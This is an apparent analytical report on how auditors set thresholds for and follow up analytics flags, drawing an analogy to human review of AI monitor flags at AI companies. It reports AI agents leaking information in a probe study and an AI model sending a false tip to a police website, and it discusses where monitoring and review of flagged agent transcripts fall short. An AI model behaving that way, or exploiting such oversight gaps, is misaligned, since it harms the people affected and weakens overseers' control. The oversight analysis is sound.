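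Auditors also had trouble getting data and didn't know what inspectors would accept, so overload probably isn't the only reason for slow adoption. Most of the published work describes pilots and proposals rather than systems in regular use.

### The Swedish pension register

Svanberg and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, thresholding, at the agency that administers occupational pensions for Swedish government employees. Employers tell the agency when someone leaves a job, but some reports are missing or wrong, and people have stayed on the register for years after leaving. The agency could not check every record by hand.

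The agency's internal audit expert supplied 131,039 records with more than 130 variables each. The expert identified 6,538 of them, or 5%, in which someone had later added or removed a termination date. The researchers treated these corrections as proof of an earlier error. They trained a supervised model on nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every record. Then they varied the probability at which the model flagged a record.

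| Probability threshold | Share of flags that were known errors | Share of known errors found | Approximate number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26% | 70% | 17,600 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 51% | 9,300 |
| 0.30 | 53% | 29% | 3,600 |
| 0.40 | 65% | 23% | 2,300 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 18% | 1,600 |

The study gives the exact count for the 0.50 threshold, which is 1,177 known errors and 435 false alarms. The other counts follow from its percentages. At 15 minutes per flag, an auditor would need about 400 hours at 0.50 and about 4,400 hours at 0.10, so choosing a threshold is partly a staffing decision. The researchers also used a method called SHAP, which shows how much each variable raised or lowered a record's score. The model gave higher scores to records from one employer and lower scores to those from another. The agency could use this difference to decide whose reporting to look into.

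Thresholding is useful, but some rule-based methods also let auditors change the number of flagged items without redesigning the system, although the researchers say none do. If a method ranks items by suspicion score, the auditor can stop after the first 100. With probabilities, the auditor can also estimate how many flags will be real, and so see roughly what a longer or shorter list would gain or lose.

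The results also depend on an unusually high error rate in the records. At the 0.50 threshold, the model flagged 0.35% of the records that had no known error. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the ledger with 100 misstatements in a million entries, it would flag 18 of the misstatements and about 3,500 correct entries. The researchers say the method is better suited to finding data errors than fraud.

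The percentages are uncertain too. The agency's past corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed, and the researchers expect many more exist. Some of the 435 false alarms may therefore be real errors, and the share of all errors that the model found could be well below 18%. The study also did not test the model on records from a later period. The researchers had no figures for the cost of a check or the value of a corrected error, so they could show the options but not say which threshold was best.

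### When an auditor may change the settings

An internal auditor can shorten the list to fit the available staff. An external auditor who uses the tool to gather evidence for an opinion has less freedom to do this, and the FRC's 2023 guidance uses the gift-card sales mentioned earlier to explain why.

When a shop makes a sale, it records a credit to revenue and a matching debit in another account. The auditor expects that account to be either cash or debtors, the account for money that customers owe. The auditor has already tested both balances, and that work gives some support to sales with a debit in either account. The tool checks every credit to revenue and flags those with the debit in any other account.

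The list is very long, and many of the outliers are sales paid for with gift cards. If these are a normal part of the shop's business, the auditor gains little by testing each one as an exception, and can instead add gift cards to the expected matches and run the tool again. The auditor may then have to test the gift card balance, because the new matches would otherwise depend on an unchecked account. The remaining outliers are the exceptions, which the auditor starts to investigate.

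Suppose the first run produced 8,300 outliers, of which 8,000 were gift card sales. The new setting removes the gift card sales and leaves 300 outliers. Another auditor might also cut the list to 300 by telling the tool to ignore every sale below $150, because the team has time for only 300. Only the first auditor has an explanation, backed by some evidence, for removing 8,000 sales from the list.

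The guidance accepts a change of settings that follows from a careful analysis of the outliers, a discussion with management about how the business works, or a second look at the underlying data. It rejects three other reasons:

- **Reducing the workload.** A team that doesn't have time to deal with the outliers should change the audit plan to get more time or people.
- **Matching last year's number of outliers.** The expectation should rest mainly on how the company operates this year.
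- **Compensating for data known to be poor.** The team should fix the data before it runs the tool. If a change of computer system spoiled only a few months of records, it can analyze the good months and test the others in a different way.

The guidance is not binding, covers only analytics without AI, and focuses on tests that gather evidence rather than help plan the audit. It therefore doesn't directly address the outlier detectors and probability models described above, but the difference between a justified cut and a convenient one applies to them too.

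### When a sample of exceptions is enough

Even with good settings, a team may have more exceptions than it can investigate. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that many countries use, addressed this problem in February 2023. Its question-and-answer document, *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology*, repeats the FRC's three objections and then says when a team may test only some of the exceptions.

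A sample is enough if it gives the auditor a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all the exceptions. The sample has to be representative, which is more likely if the exceptions are similar. If they aren't, the auditor can first group similar exceptions together, for instance by amount or by a date on which many of them occurred, and then sample within each group. Where sampling won't support a conclusion, the auditor can test every exception or test the original population in some other way. Like the FRC, the IAASB expects other evidence about the entries that the tool did not flag.

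Sampling the exceptions and raising the threshold both reduce the work, but the auditor learns different things from each. In the ledger with a million entries, the looser threshold produced 10,089 flags. A random sample of 1,060 of them would contain only nine or ten real misstatements, whereas the stricter threshold would find 60 for the same effort. But the auditor could use the sample to estimate, with a wide margin of error, that the full list contains about 90, and would learn nothing from the stricter threshold about the 30 it dropped. The stricter threshold is therefore better for correcting errors, but an auditor who has to reach a conclusion about the whole account has good reason to sample.

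The IAASB is less strict about tests that only help the auditor plan. The auditor may not need to look into every unusual item, because these tests aren't meant to catch individual misstatements. In the IAASB's example, a chart shows unexpectedly high sales of certain products in some months. The auditor asks the sales director and learns of a new bonus plan for selling those products, which raises the risk of fictitious sales. The auditor can then plan more testing of sales without having investigated each unusual figure. In the United States, the PCAOB has its own rule on investigating flagged items.

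Wei and colleagues first set their threshold at the 75th percentile, the cut-off the audit team used for its suspicion scores. Where that gave more than 100 items, they kept only the top 100, because the auditors agreed that this was a reasonable number to investigate. They then dropped items below $10,000, which the audit team considered immaterial for this client. Unlike the dollar limit, the cap of 100 is based on how much people can read rather than on which errors matter. Such a cap is defensible in a test that assesses risk, but if the team had wanted to use the list as evidence that an account was correct, it would have needed a separate reason to ignore the items ranked below the top 100.

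### Thresholds for AI monitors

These cases suggest that AI companies will set their overseers' thresholds by how many flagged items reviewers can handle, unless someone has to justify the thresholds on other grounds. The pension researchers recommend choosing a number of flagged items that staff can handle, Wei and colleagues' auditors accepted a cap for that reason, and two standard-setters saw a need to warn auditors against setting thresholds this way. These cases don't show how often auditors do so, and applying them to AI companies is an analogy.

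The most detailed figures on AI monitors come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), in which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues combined numbers that AI companies had published separately. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitors. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work every week. That is one or two of every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000. OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions go to further review.

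If each flag took 15 minutes to read, as in the ledger example, reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, the work of more than 600 full-time reviewers. Reading 50 would take about 12 hours. Reviewer capacity therefore seems to limit how many transcripts people read, but it doesn't seem to set the monitor's threshold, which lets through 2,000 times as many. In the audit cases, staff limits affected the tool's own threshold. At Anthropic, they seem to apply one step later, to the AI systems that decide which flags people see. The published numbers don't show how the company chose either cut-off, so they are consistent with a modified version of the prediction but do not prove it.

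They also don't include the share of flags that are real, which is needed to judge whether the filtering is safe. If one flag in 1,000 were real, there would be 100 real cases a week, but people read only 50. Those 50 might be mostly real cases, or the filter might discard almost all the real ones. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarizing and human review steps.

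By the IAASB's test for samples, the 50 transcripts people read aren't a representative sample of the 100,000, because a filter selected them. The reviewers' findings therefore can't support a conclusion about the rest. Even a random sample of 50 would be weak evidence. If reviewers found nothing wrong in any of them, they could be fairly confident only that less than about 6% of the flags were real, which would still allow for up to 6,000 real cases that week. A company could learn much more about what the filter discards by also reading a few hundred random flags.

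A stricter threshold gives a monitor fewer false flags but makes it miss more real cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals, to detect calls in which an AI agent leaks information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe catches most of the leaking calls. But an agent makes many calls in one episode of work, and 59% of episodes contain at least one flag. A stricter threshold flags only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refuses to leak, but it catches only 21% of the leaking calls. For a million harmless calls, the first rate would produce 50,000 false flags and the second 1,000.

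The paper bases the choice of threshold on what happens after a flag. The looser setting suits a system that sends single calls to a reviewer. The stricter one suits a system that stops the agent, because the looser one would stop more than half of all episodes. A developer could write down and defend a threshold chosen for this reason, but not one chosen to match the number of available reviewers. The stricter threshold has to be set on episodes that the researchers did not use to train the probe, because a threshold set on the training episodes did not carry over to new ones.

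Reviewers' capacity is still a limit. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents would keep acting in the meantime.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that companies set a maximum review load for each reviewer in advance. If the load exceeded that limit, the company would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Automated policies could approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people would review those that are irreversible, new or high-impact. This is close to the FRC's position that a team without enough time should change its plan and leave the parameters alone. Following the proposal would mean running the system more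 slowly or adding staff. Raising the threshold for flagging would be easier, and nobody outside the company could tell from the number of reviewed flags that it had done so.

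## How often people investigate what a tool flags

An analytics tool flags items that cross a threshold, but a flagged error stays in the accounts unless someone looks into it. The auditor reviewing the flags usually has a tight budget and knows from experience that most are harmless. Researchers have studied how auditors respond to flags mainly by giving them fictional cases and changing one detail at a time.

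### One red flag and 173 auditors

Li and colleagues tested whether auditors treat a red flag differently when someone else built the test that revealed it. The 173 auditors in the study came from four firms in the Netherlands and had an average of four and a half years of experience. Each auditor judged whether the sales of a fictional company's sporting goods division looked right, then decided whether to do more testing.

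The division's sales had grown, in line with its budget, industry trends and related accounts. But its nonfinancial measures, such as the numbers of customers and employees, had fallen sharply. A company that reports higher sales while losing customers and staff may be inventing some of the sales. In 2009, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman found the same mismatch at fraudulent companies.

The researchers gave 139 of the auditors the same five charts, one of which showed the mismatch, but varied where the charts appeared to come from. Thirty-five auditors planned the charts and built one of them in Excel. The researchers told another 34 that a colleague called Sam had made them. The other 70 got Sam's charts with a memo that described the data, the checks and the 20 hours of work behind them. The researchers told all 139 that their work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline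 was close.

| Group | Auditors | Wanted more testing | Raised the red flag with the client or their own manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% |

Auditors who had helped develop the charts were about twice as likely to want more testing as those who had inherited them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction). In the researchers' logistic regression, the odds of wanting more testing were about 70% lower for auditors who had inherited the charts (coefficient −1.19). The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 50 percentage points.

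The memo's effect on further testing is much less certain. The rise from 26% to 34% could easily be chance (p = 0.21), although a press release on the published article, NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, quotes Brazel calling the result "substantially better". The memo did make auditors more likely to raise the red flag with someone, from 21% to 47% (p < 0.01). The two results may differ because telling a manager about a problem takes a few minutes, whereas more testing takes hours that the team no longer has. The experiment did not test this explanation.

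The last column of the table is the stricter measure of follow-up because it counts only people who mentioned the red flag itself or planned tests of the nonfinancial measures. An auditor could want more testing for some other reason. By this measure, 37% of those who developed the charts followed up, against 21% of those who inherited them, a difference that is only suggestive (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The press release says that the 54% also went to their boss or to the client's management, but the October 2023 draft records those actions separately.

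The groups noticed the red flag about equally often and were equally confident that the charts were reliable. The difference therefore arose after the auditors had seen the problem, when they decided whether to act on it, so training them to read charts better would not have closed the gap.

The remaining 34 auditors worked from the underlying data without charts. Of these, 53% raised the red flag, significantly more than the 21% of auditors with inherited charts, but they were not significantly more likely to want further testing. They spent 42% more time on the information than the auditors who had helped develop the charts, and opened the raw data more often.

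### Whose test is it?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "yours" even if you don't legally own it. People develop this feeling by controlling a thing, knowing it well, and putting their own time and effort into it. Someone who feels that a test is theirs also feels responsible for what happens to its results. An auditor who inherits a test had little control over how it was built and put no work into it, but can still get to know it, which is why the researchers thought a memo might help.

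The researchers asked the auditors to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they felt they owned the charts. Those who had helped develop the charts averaged 4.7, and those who had inherited them 3.6 (p = 0.06). The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, and found a significant path from developing the charts, through ownership, to wanting more testing.

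This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned the story about the charts, but they couldn't randomly assign the feeling of ownership, so the real cause might be another feeling that accompanies it. Ownership also didn't explain the memo's effect in the group as a whole. The memo seemed to work mainly on auditors with high empathy scores, of whom 55% raised the flag with it and 11% without it. Those subgroups are small, and the researchers looked at them only after the main analysis didn't show the path they expected.

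Participants said they had inherited 38% of the analytics they used in practice, and engagement teams often receive their anomalies from a central team. Sam was on the same team, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the test comes from a distant department. The effect could be weaker if auditors respect the specialists' work, or stronger if they know even less about how the test was built.

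The experiment may also understate the effect of developing a test. Auditors in the development group built one simple chart in a few minutes, and the researchers told them they had done the rest. People who spend weeks on a real test might feel much more responsible for it.

### What false alarms do to follow-up

The auditors in that experiment had one red flag to consider. A real tool may produce hundreds, and Li notes in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* that budgets don't allow auditors to investigate them all. How often past flags were false is likely to affect which ones they choose.

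*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) found that practicing auditors responded to a tool's red flags with less skepticism when the tool had a higher false-positive rate. Consistent rewards for skepticism made auditors more skeptical overall, but did not help when the false-positive rate was high. The abstract doesn't report the rates used or the size of the effects, so it doesn't show how much follow-up falls as false alarms rise.

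Investigating fewer flags is reasonable if each one is less likely to be real. It becomes dangerous when the auditor dismisses the whole list, including any real misstatements on it. Auditors can develop this habit from experience, because real misstatements are rare. An early draft of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 audit samples from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. In the draft's own experiment, 26% of the auditors had never found a material misstatement in their careers.

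### The outcome effect

An auditor who investigates a flag and finds nothing has still spent hours, delayed other work and perhaps annoyed the client. The draft uses the term *costly skepticism* for skepticism that was appropriate given what the auditor knew and had downsides like these, but did not uncover a misstatement. Because most flags are false, most justified investigations find no misstatement.

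Supervisors seem to judge such work by what it turns up rather than by whether it was sensible at the time. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated a 2016 study in which evaluators rated staff who had shown an appropriate level of skepticism. Evaluators rewarded staff who found a misstatement and penalized those who did not, which researchers call the outcome effect. The 2019 study also tested a way to reduce the effect, but it failed.

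The effect has persisted in other settings. According to the draft on rewards, supervisors did not reward costly skepticism even when the auditor had asked for approval beforehand or had recorded the reason for going over budget. Hours and budgets are easy to measure, and firms rank auditors against their peers to decide on raises and promotions, so a small difference in ratings can affect an auditor's career.

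Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation that supervisors punish staff who investigate and find nothing. In two experiments with practicing auditors, they separated the effect of the decision to investigate from the effects of its result and of going over budget. They also found that supervisors gave higher ratings to staff who uncovered a misstatement, but concluded that supervisors were rewarding those staff rather than punishing the ones who found nothing. Staff who found nothing weren't penalized for going over budget either.

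The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Suppose a supervisor rates an auditor 5 out of 10 for ordinary work, 5 for investigating a flag that turns out to be harmless, and 7 for finding a misstatement. Compared with ordinary work, finding a misstatement adds two points and a fruitless investigation changes nothing. Someone who compares only the last two ratings might instead see a two-point penalty for finding nothing. Even without a penalty, the auditor has little to gain from investigating. If one flag in 100 is real, each investigation raises the auditor's rating by an average of 0.02 points, and the auditor may have to work late to do it.

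### When a reward backfires

Auditors may lack incentives for costly skepticism, but Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* that rewarding it can make them less skeptical. A university account of the study, *Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021), describes three experiments.

In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years of experience worked on a case similar to the one in the Netherlands, which contained a minor, moderate or severe red flag. The case said they had already investigated something earlier in the audit and found nothing. Half learned that their supervisor had given them a good evaluation for that investigation, and the other half learned that they had received a middling one. The auditors with the good evaluation were less likely to act on the new red flag.

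The draft's explanation is that auditors know supervisors seldom reward this kind of work, so they took the good evaluation as luck that probably wouldn't happen again and preferred to protect what they had gained rather than risk another fruitless investigation. The rewarded auditors could tell that a severe red flag was more inconsistent with the client's figures than a minor one, but they were no more likely to act on it. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe flag.

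The second experiment compared 36 auditors with 52 graduate students in accounting. After a reward, the auditors again became less likely to follow up, but the students became more likely to do so. The students were not surprised by the reward, which suggests that auditors learn on the job not to expect one.

In the third experiment, the researchers told half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. Those students identified and investigated red flags more often. This is encouraging, but students haven't spent years learning what supervisors actually reward. The evidence for practicing auditors comes from Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, who found that consistent rewards helped only at lower false-positive rates.

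Consistency seems to depend on people further up the hierarchy. The draft also includes a survey of 127 audit supervisors, who gave higher ratings for costly skepticism if they thought their own superiors would reward them for it. A firm is unlikely to change much if it tells supervisors to reward fruitless investigations but still judges them on their budgets.

### From a flagged error to a caught one

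A tool helps catch an error only if three things happen in succession:

P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(investigated if flagged) × P(recognized if investigated)

The first factor is the tool's detection rate, the second is the follow-up rate, and the third is the chance that someone who investigates realizes that the item is wrong instead of accepting an innocent explanation. The table's follow-up rates are the shares of auditors in the Dutch experiment who wanted more testing, and the third factor is assumed to be 100%.

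| | Flagged | Investigated | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited test | 90% | 26% | 23% |
| Inherited test with a better tool | 99% | 26% | 26% |
| Same tool, with auditors who helped develop the test | 90% | 54% | 49% |

If auditors follow up only 26% of the tool's correct flags, raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% increases the share of errors caught by only about two percentage points. Raising follow-up from 26% to 54% more than doubles that share. Even with a perfect tool, auditors who follow up 26% of correct flags would catch no more than 26% of errors. On the stricter measure, which counts only auditors who took up the red flag itself, auditors using the tool that detects 90% of errors would catch 19% of errors with an inherited test and 33% with one they helped develop.

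These rates come from a single hypothetical case, in which each auditor saw one red flag under time pressure. They illustrate the calculation and why follow-up matters, but they don't estimate how many errors real audits catch. Assuming perfect recognition also makes every result in the table too high. If auditors accepted a false explanation for half the real errors they investigated, every result would be halved.

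In practice, the number of items a tool flags also affects how often people investigate them. In the earlier example of a ledger with 100 misstatements, a loose threshold flagged 90 of them along with about 10,000 false alarms, and a strict threshold flagged 60 along with about 1,000. Suppose auditors follow up 26% of the flags on the long list and 54% of those on the short one. They would then catch about 23 misstatements with the loose threshold and 32 with the strict one. The strict threshold would lead to more catches, even though it flags fewer misstatements, because auditors take the shorter list more seriously.

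The two follow-up rates in this example come from a different experiment, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. The loose threshold detects one and a half times as many errors, so it catches more only if its follow-up rate is more than two-thirds of the rate for the strict threshold. A vendor can't tell whether this holds by testing the tool alone.

### No published rates from real audits

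No published figure appears to exist for the share of flagged items that auditors investigate in real audits. *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022) reviewed dozens of studies of audit technology and still left open whether auditors check every anomaly or only a sample. This gap is not surprising, since the largest UK firms could not give their regulator reliable figures even on how often teams used each tool.

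The rate probably varies a lot with the type of test. In the FRC's example of the fictional retailer, the team must follow up every journal entry above the threshold, so a team that follows the method would report a follow-up rate of 100%. If it were short of time, it would have to save time elsewhere, for instance by raising the threshold or accepting management's explanation more quickly. The auditors in the Netherlands were looking at a chart and could decide for themselves whether it called for more work. A rate of 26% is much more plausible when follow-up is left to the auditor's judgment than when it is mandatory.

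A firm could fairly easily measure how often its own auditors investigate flagged items by counting the flags, recording which ones someone investigated beyond reading the flag, and noting what they found. It could also plant a few known errors in test files to see how often a team investigates an actual error.

### Reviewers at AI companies

If AI oversight follows the same pattern, AI overseers will keep getting better at finding problems, but people will investigate too few of them. This prediction is an analogy based mostly on experiments, and the evidence about AI so far supports only part of it.

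The clearest support comes from the volume of alerts. In Pistillo and colleagues' figures for Anthropic, people read about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, a follow-up rate of 0.05%. That is about 500 times lower than the rate for inherited charts, but the two rates measure different things. The auditors saw a red flag and chose not to pursue it, whereas other AI systems filter out most of Anthropic's flags before human reviewers see them.

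The chain at Anthropic therefore has an extra step:

P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(passed on by the filter) × P(investigated by a person) × P(recognized)

Each factor here is conditional on the steps before it, so people's follow-up rate covers only the flags that the filter passes on. If people read all of these carefully, that rate is close to 100%, and the filter could be the weakest step. But people may be the weakest step if they only skim, for example when they have 50 summaries to read. The published numbers don't distinguish between these cases, so they don't show that people neglect the flags they receive.

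Approval rates for permission requests are hard to interpret for a different reason. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file, and the developer can count how often the user agrees. A high approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests before clicking "yes". Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which a careful person would refuse. A user who refuses exactly those 20 has an approval rate of 98%, but so does a user who refuses 20 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones.

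An overall approval rate therefore doesn't show how well people catch requests they should refuse. A developer could estimate that by planting such requests in a controlled test and measuring how often users refuse them. Auditors became less skeptical as false alarms increased, and users may do the same when nearly every request is harmless, because each harmless request is in effect a false alarm. A developer who wants users to read the requests should probably start by asking for permission less often.

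Delays in dealing with incidents are also evidence. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

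Those two months fit the prediction, but a simpler explanation is that nothing flagged the tip until September, in which case more diligent reviewers would have made no difference. Follow-up was the problem if a monitor flagged the tip in July and the flag then sat in a queue. To show which step failed, a company would have to publish more than a single date for the whole incident. It would have to say when the action took place, when a system first flagged it, when a person first read the flag, and when someone decided to act.

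### An AI that investigates every flag

There is good reason to think the audit experience won't carry over to AI systems. Auditors ignore flags because investigating them takes hours, but an AI system can open the transcript, read the surrounding code, check the logs and write up its findings for very little money. It can do this for every flag, even on weekends and during an emergency. No supervisor rates it on keeping to a time budget, and it presumably puts in the same effort whether or not it helped build the monitor.

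If a tool detects 90% of problems, and an AI investigates every flag and recognizes 80% of the real problems among them, the AI catches 72% of all problems. Auditors with an inherited test would catch 23% even if they never made a mistake, because they leave many flags uninvestigated. The AI would do better than those auditors as long as it recognized more than 26% of the real problems it investigated.

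An AI investigator could also make the remaining human work more worthwhile. Suppose the loose threshold again produces 90 real flags and 9,999 false ones. If the AI confirms 80% of the real flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, it passes on 72 real problems and about 100 false alarms. People would then have about 172 items to read instead of 10,089, and 42% of them would be real instead of 0.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that AI might help auditors in this way, by screening out the false positives that discourage them.

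The result depends heavily on the assumed 80% and 1%. If the investigator wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags, people would get about 1,000 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags on their list would be real problems. The 18 real problems the investigator dismissed are also harder to notice than unread flags, which at least stay in the backlog, because each dismissal comes with a written explanation of why the flag is harmless. A company can only find these mistakes if someone checks a sample of the dismissed flags or plants known problems among them.

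Incentives like those that discourage auditors from investigating could also affect AI investigators. A developer who trains or adjusts an AI investigator will probably see its false alarms every day, because they take up reviewers' time, but will rarely learn about the real problems it dismissed. If the developer corrects only the errors they see, the investigator will gradually confirm fewer flags. The developer would be acting like a supervisor who marks staff down for investigations that find nothing. This is a conjecture based on the incentives, and none of the audit experiments tested it.

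### The decisions that remain with people

Automated investigation establishes what happened, but someone still has to decide what to do about it, and automation doesn't make that decision easier. In auditing, much of the difficulty is in that decision. Asking a finance director why sales rose while customers left takes little time, but it can damage a relationship the firm depends on. At an AI company, the equivalent is telling colleagues that a release has to wait, or cutting off an agent that other teams rely on.

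Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents it disclosed in October. An AI system could have recommended that step, but a company would normally want a manager to take responsibility for stopping work across many teams. People also have to decide whether to notify an outsider, such as the police department that received the false tip. They choose what counts as a problem and how much evidence justifies an interruption.

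A company can delegate some of these decisions in advance, for instance by letting a monitor stop any agent that tries to delete its own logs. But when the evidence is ambiguous and interrupting the agent is expensive, a person still has to make the final decision whether to act, and can ignore the AI investigator's report just like any other flag.

Skepticism that takes extra time and finds nothing is likely to matter most here. An engineer who delays a release because of an alert that turns out to be harmless is like an auditor who went over budget and found nothing. If managers remember the delay and forget that the decision was sensible, the next engineer will be more hesitant to act on an alert. The experiments suggest that one conspicuous bonus for a false alarm won't solve this, and might make it worse among staff who don't expect another. Managers would have to support reasonable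 delays consistently, and do so before anyone knows whether the alert was harmless.

A cheaper measure could be to give reviewers who receive an alert a short account of how the monitor works, who built it and what it tends to get wrong, like the memo in the Dutch experiment. Auditors who read that memo were more than twice as likely to raise the red flag with someone, but not clearly more likely to ask for further testing. Such an account might therefore help most where a reviewer only has to pass the matter to someone with the authority to act.

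A company that lets AI choose which flags to follow up is also still responsible for the result. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko describe two experiments on how jurors might judge a failed audit. In one, by Kipp and colleagues, people eligible for jury duty judged the auditors more negligent if AI, rather than a person, had chosen which exceptions to follow up. In the other, by Lowe and colleagues, mock jurors could more easily imagine the failure being avoided when the tool had flagged the misstated transactions. An AI company that logs every alert likewise keeps a record of the warnings it didn't act on. The participants were recruited online and read about hypothetical lawsuits, so actual courts may judge differently.

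## When people trust a tool too much or too little

How often auditors follow up on a tool's flags doesn't show whether they judged the tool correctly. Ignoring a harmless flag saves time, and an auditor who accepts a clean result from a poor test may miss a misstatement that was never flagged. People can make three mistakes with a tool's output, and each requires different evidence to establish.

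Someone who accepts a tool's clean result with too little checking is overrelying on the tool. Agreeing with the tool doesn't prove overreliance, because the tool may be right. To detect it, a researcher has to plant an error that the tool misses and see whether people catch it, or change only a test's result and see whether people's opinion of the test changes too.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct warning. Researchers can detect it by checking whether people dismiss warnings known to be real, or act on a warning from one source but discount the identical warning from another.

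People can also check too much. Extra checking may uncover something, so to show that it was excessive, a study has to show either that people did it in response to a detail unrelated to risk or that it didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

### A clean result makes a weak test look strong

In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) asked 67 auditors with about three years' experience to check the interest income of a fictional bank. The auditors multiplied the bank's average loan balance for the year by its average interest rate and compared the result with the bank's reported figure. The test is weak because errors in different quarters or types of loan can cancel out in an annual average.

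The materiality threshold in the case was $525,000. The calculation differed from the bank's figure by $146,200 for some of the auditors and by $792,300 for the others. The auditors then rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. Those who found no material difference rated it 3.9 on average, while those who found one rated the evidence from the same test 2.9.

Both groups then repeated the calculation with quarterly figures for each type of loan, and this second test pointed to a material misstatement. When they rated the first test again, their averages were 2.7 and 2.8. The auditors with the clean result evidently knew enough to see that the first test was weak, but had not applied that knowledge. To check whether they had lowered their rating only because the second test contradicted the first, the researchers added another group in which both tests came out clean. Those auditors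 also lowered their rating, from 3.7 to 3.1.

An auditor can be right to believe the accounts and still trust the test too much. Suppose that 5% of accounts contain a material misstatement, and that the test shows a large difference for 60% of the misstated accounts and 30% of the correct ones. If the test shows no large difference, the chance of a misstatement falls from 5% to about 3%. The auditor can then be about 97% confident in the accounts, but the test has added only about two percentage points to that confidence.

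Auditors have a reason to welcome a clean result. Glover and his coauthors asked 68 other auditors which outcome they would rather see, and 56 preferred no significant difference, mostly because it means less work. The problem seems to occur in real audits too. In 2000, a panel of the US Public Oversight Board found that when auditors used comparisons of this kind as their main test, about 20% were too weak for the purpose, despite supervisors' reviews.

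None of this demonstrates automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The auditors did the arithmetic themselves. To isolate automation bias, researchers would have to give auditors the same clean result from a machine and from a person.

The closest evidence shows how much people rely on software, not whether they rely on it too much. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) summarizes two experiments by Ulla and Commerford, in which experienced auditors evaluated a patent's valuation and people with business degrees estimated a patent's value. When the value was hard to predict, both groups relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one. The difference was much smaller when uncertainty was low. People therefore favored the learning algorithm, which is less transparent, when they were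 least able to check it. But a learning algorithm may be better at hard predictions, so their preference may have been sensible.

### The same warning from a person and from an AI system

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested auditors for it and found that they proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist, especially when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

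*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, describes the participants as 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with an average of four years' experience. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, an estimate of how much borrowers will fail to repay. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors learned that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. Both groups received the same calculations and the same description of their reliability.

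The researchers also varied how the bank had updated the value of the property behind its loans. In one version the bank applied market price data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its loan staff's judgment. The table shows the average correction auditors proposed.

| How the bank valued the property | Contrary evidence from human specialists | Contrary evidence from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
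| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of loan staff | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

The source of the evidence made a statistically significant difference only in the first row, where auditors with the AI evidence proposed 40% of the full correction and those with the human evidence proposed about 70%. The evidence was otherwise the same, so its quality can't explain the gap. The case gives no correct figure, but the smaller correction is probably worse, because the bank had used only the two most favorable of three price indices, while the auditors' firm had used all three.

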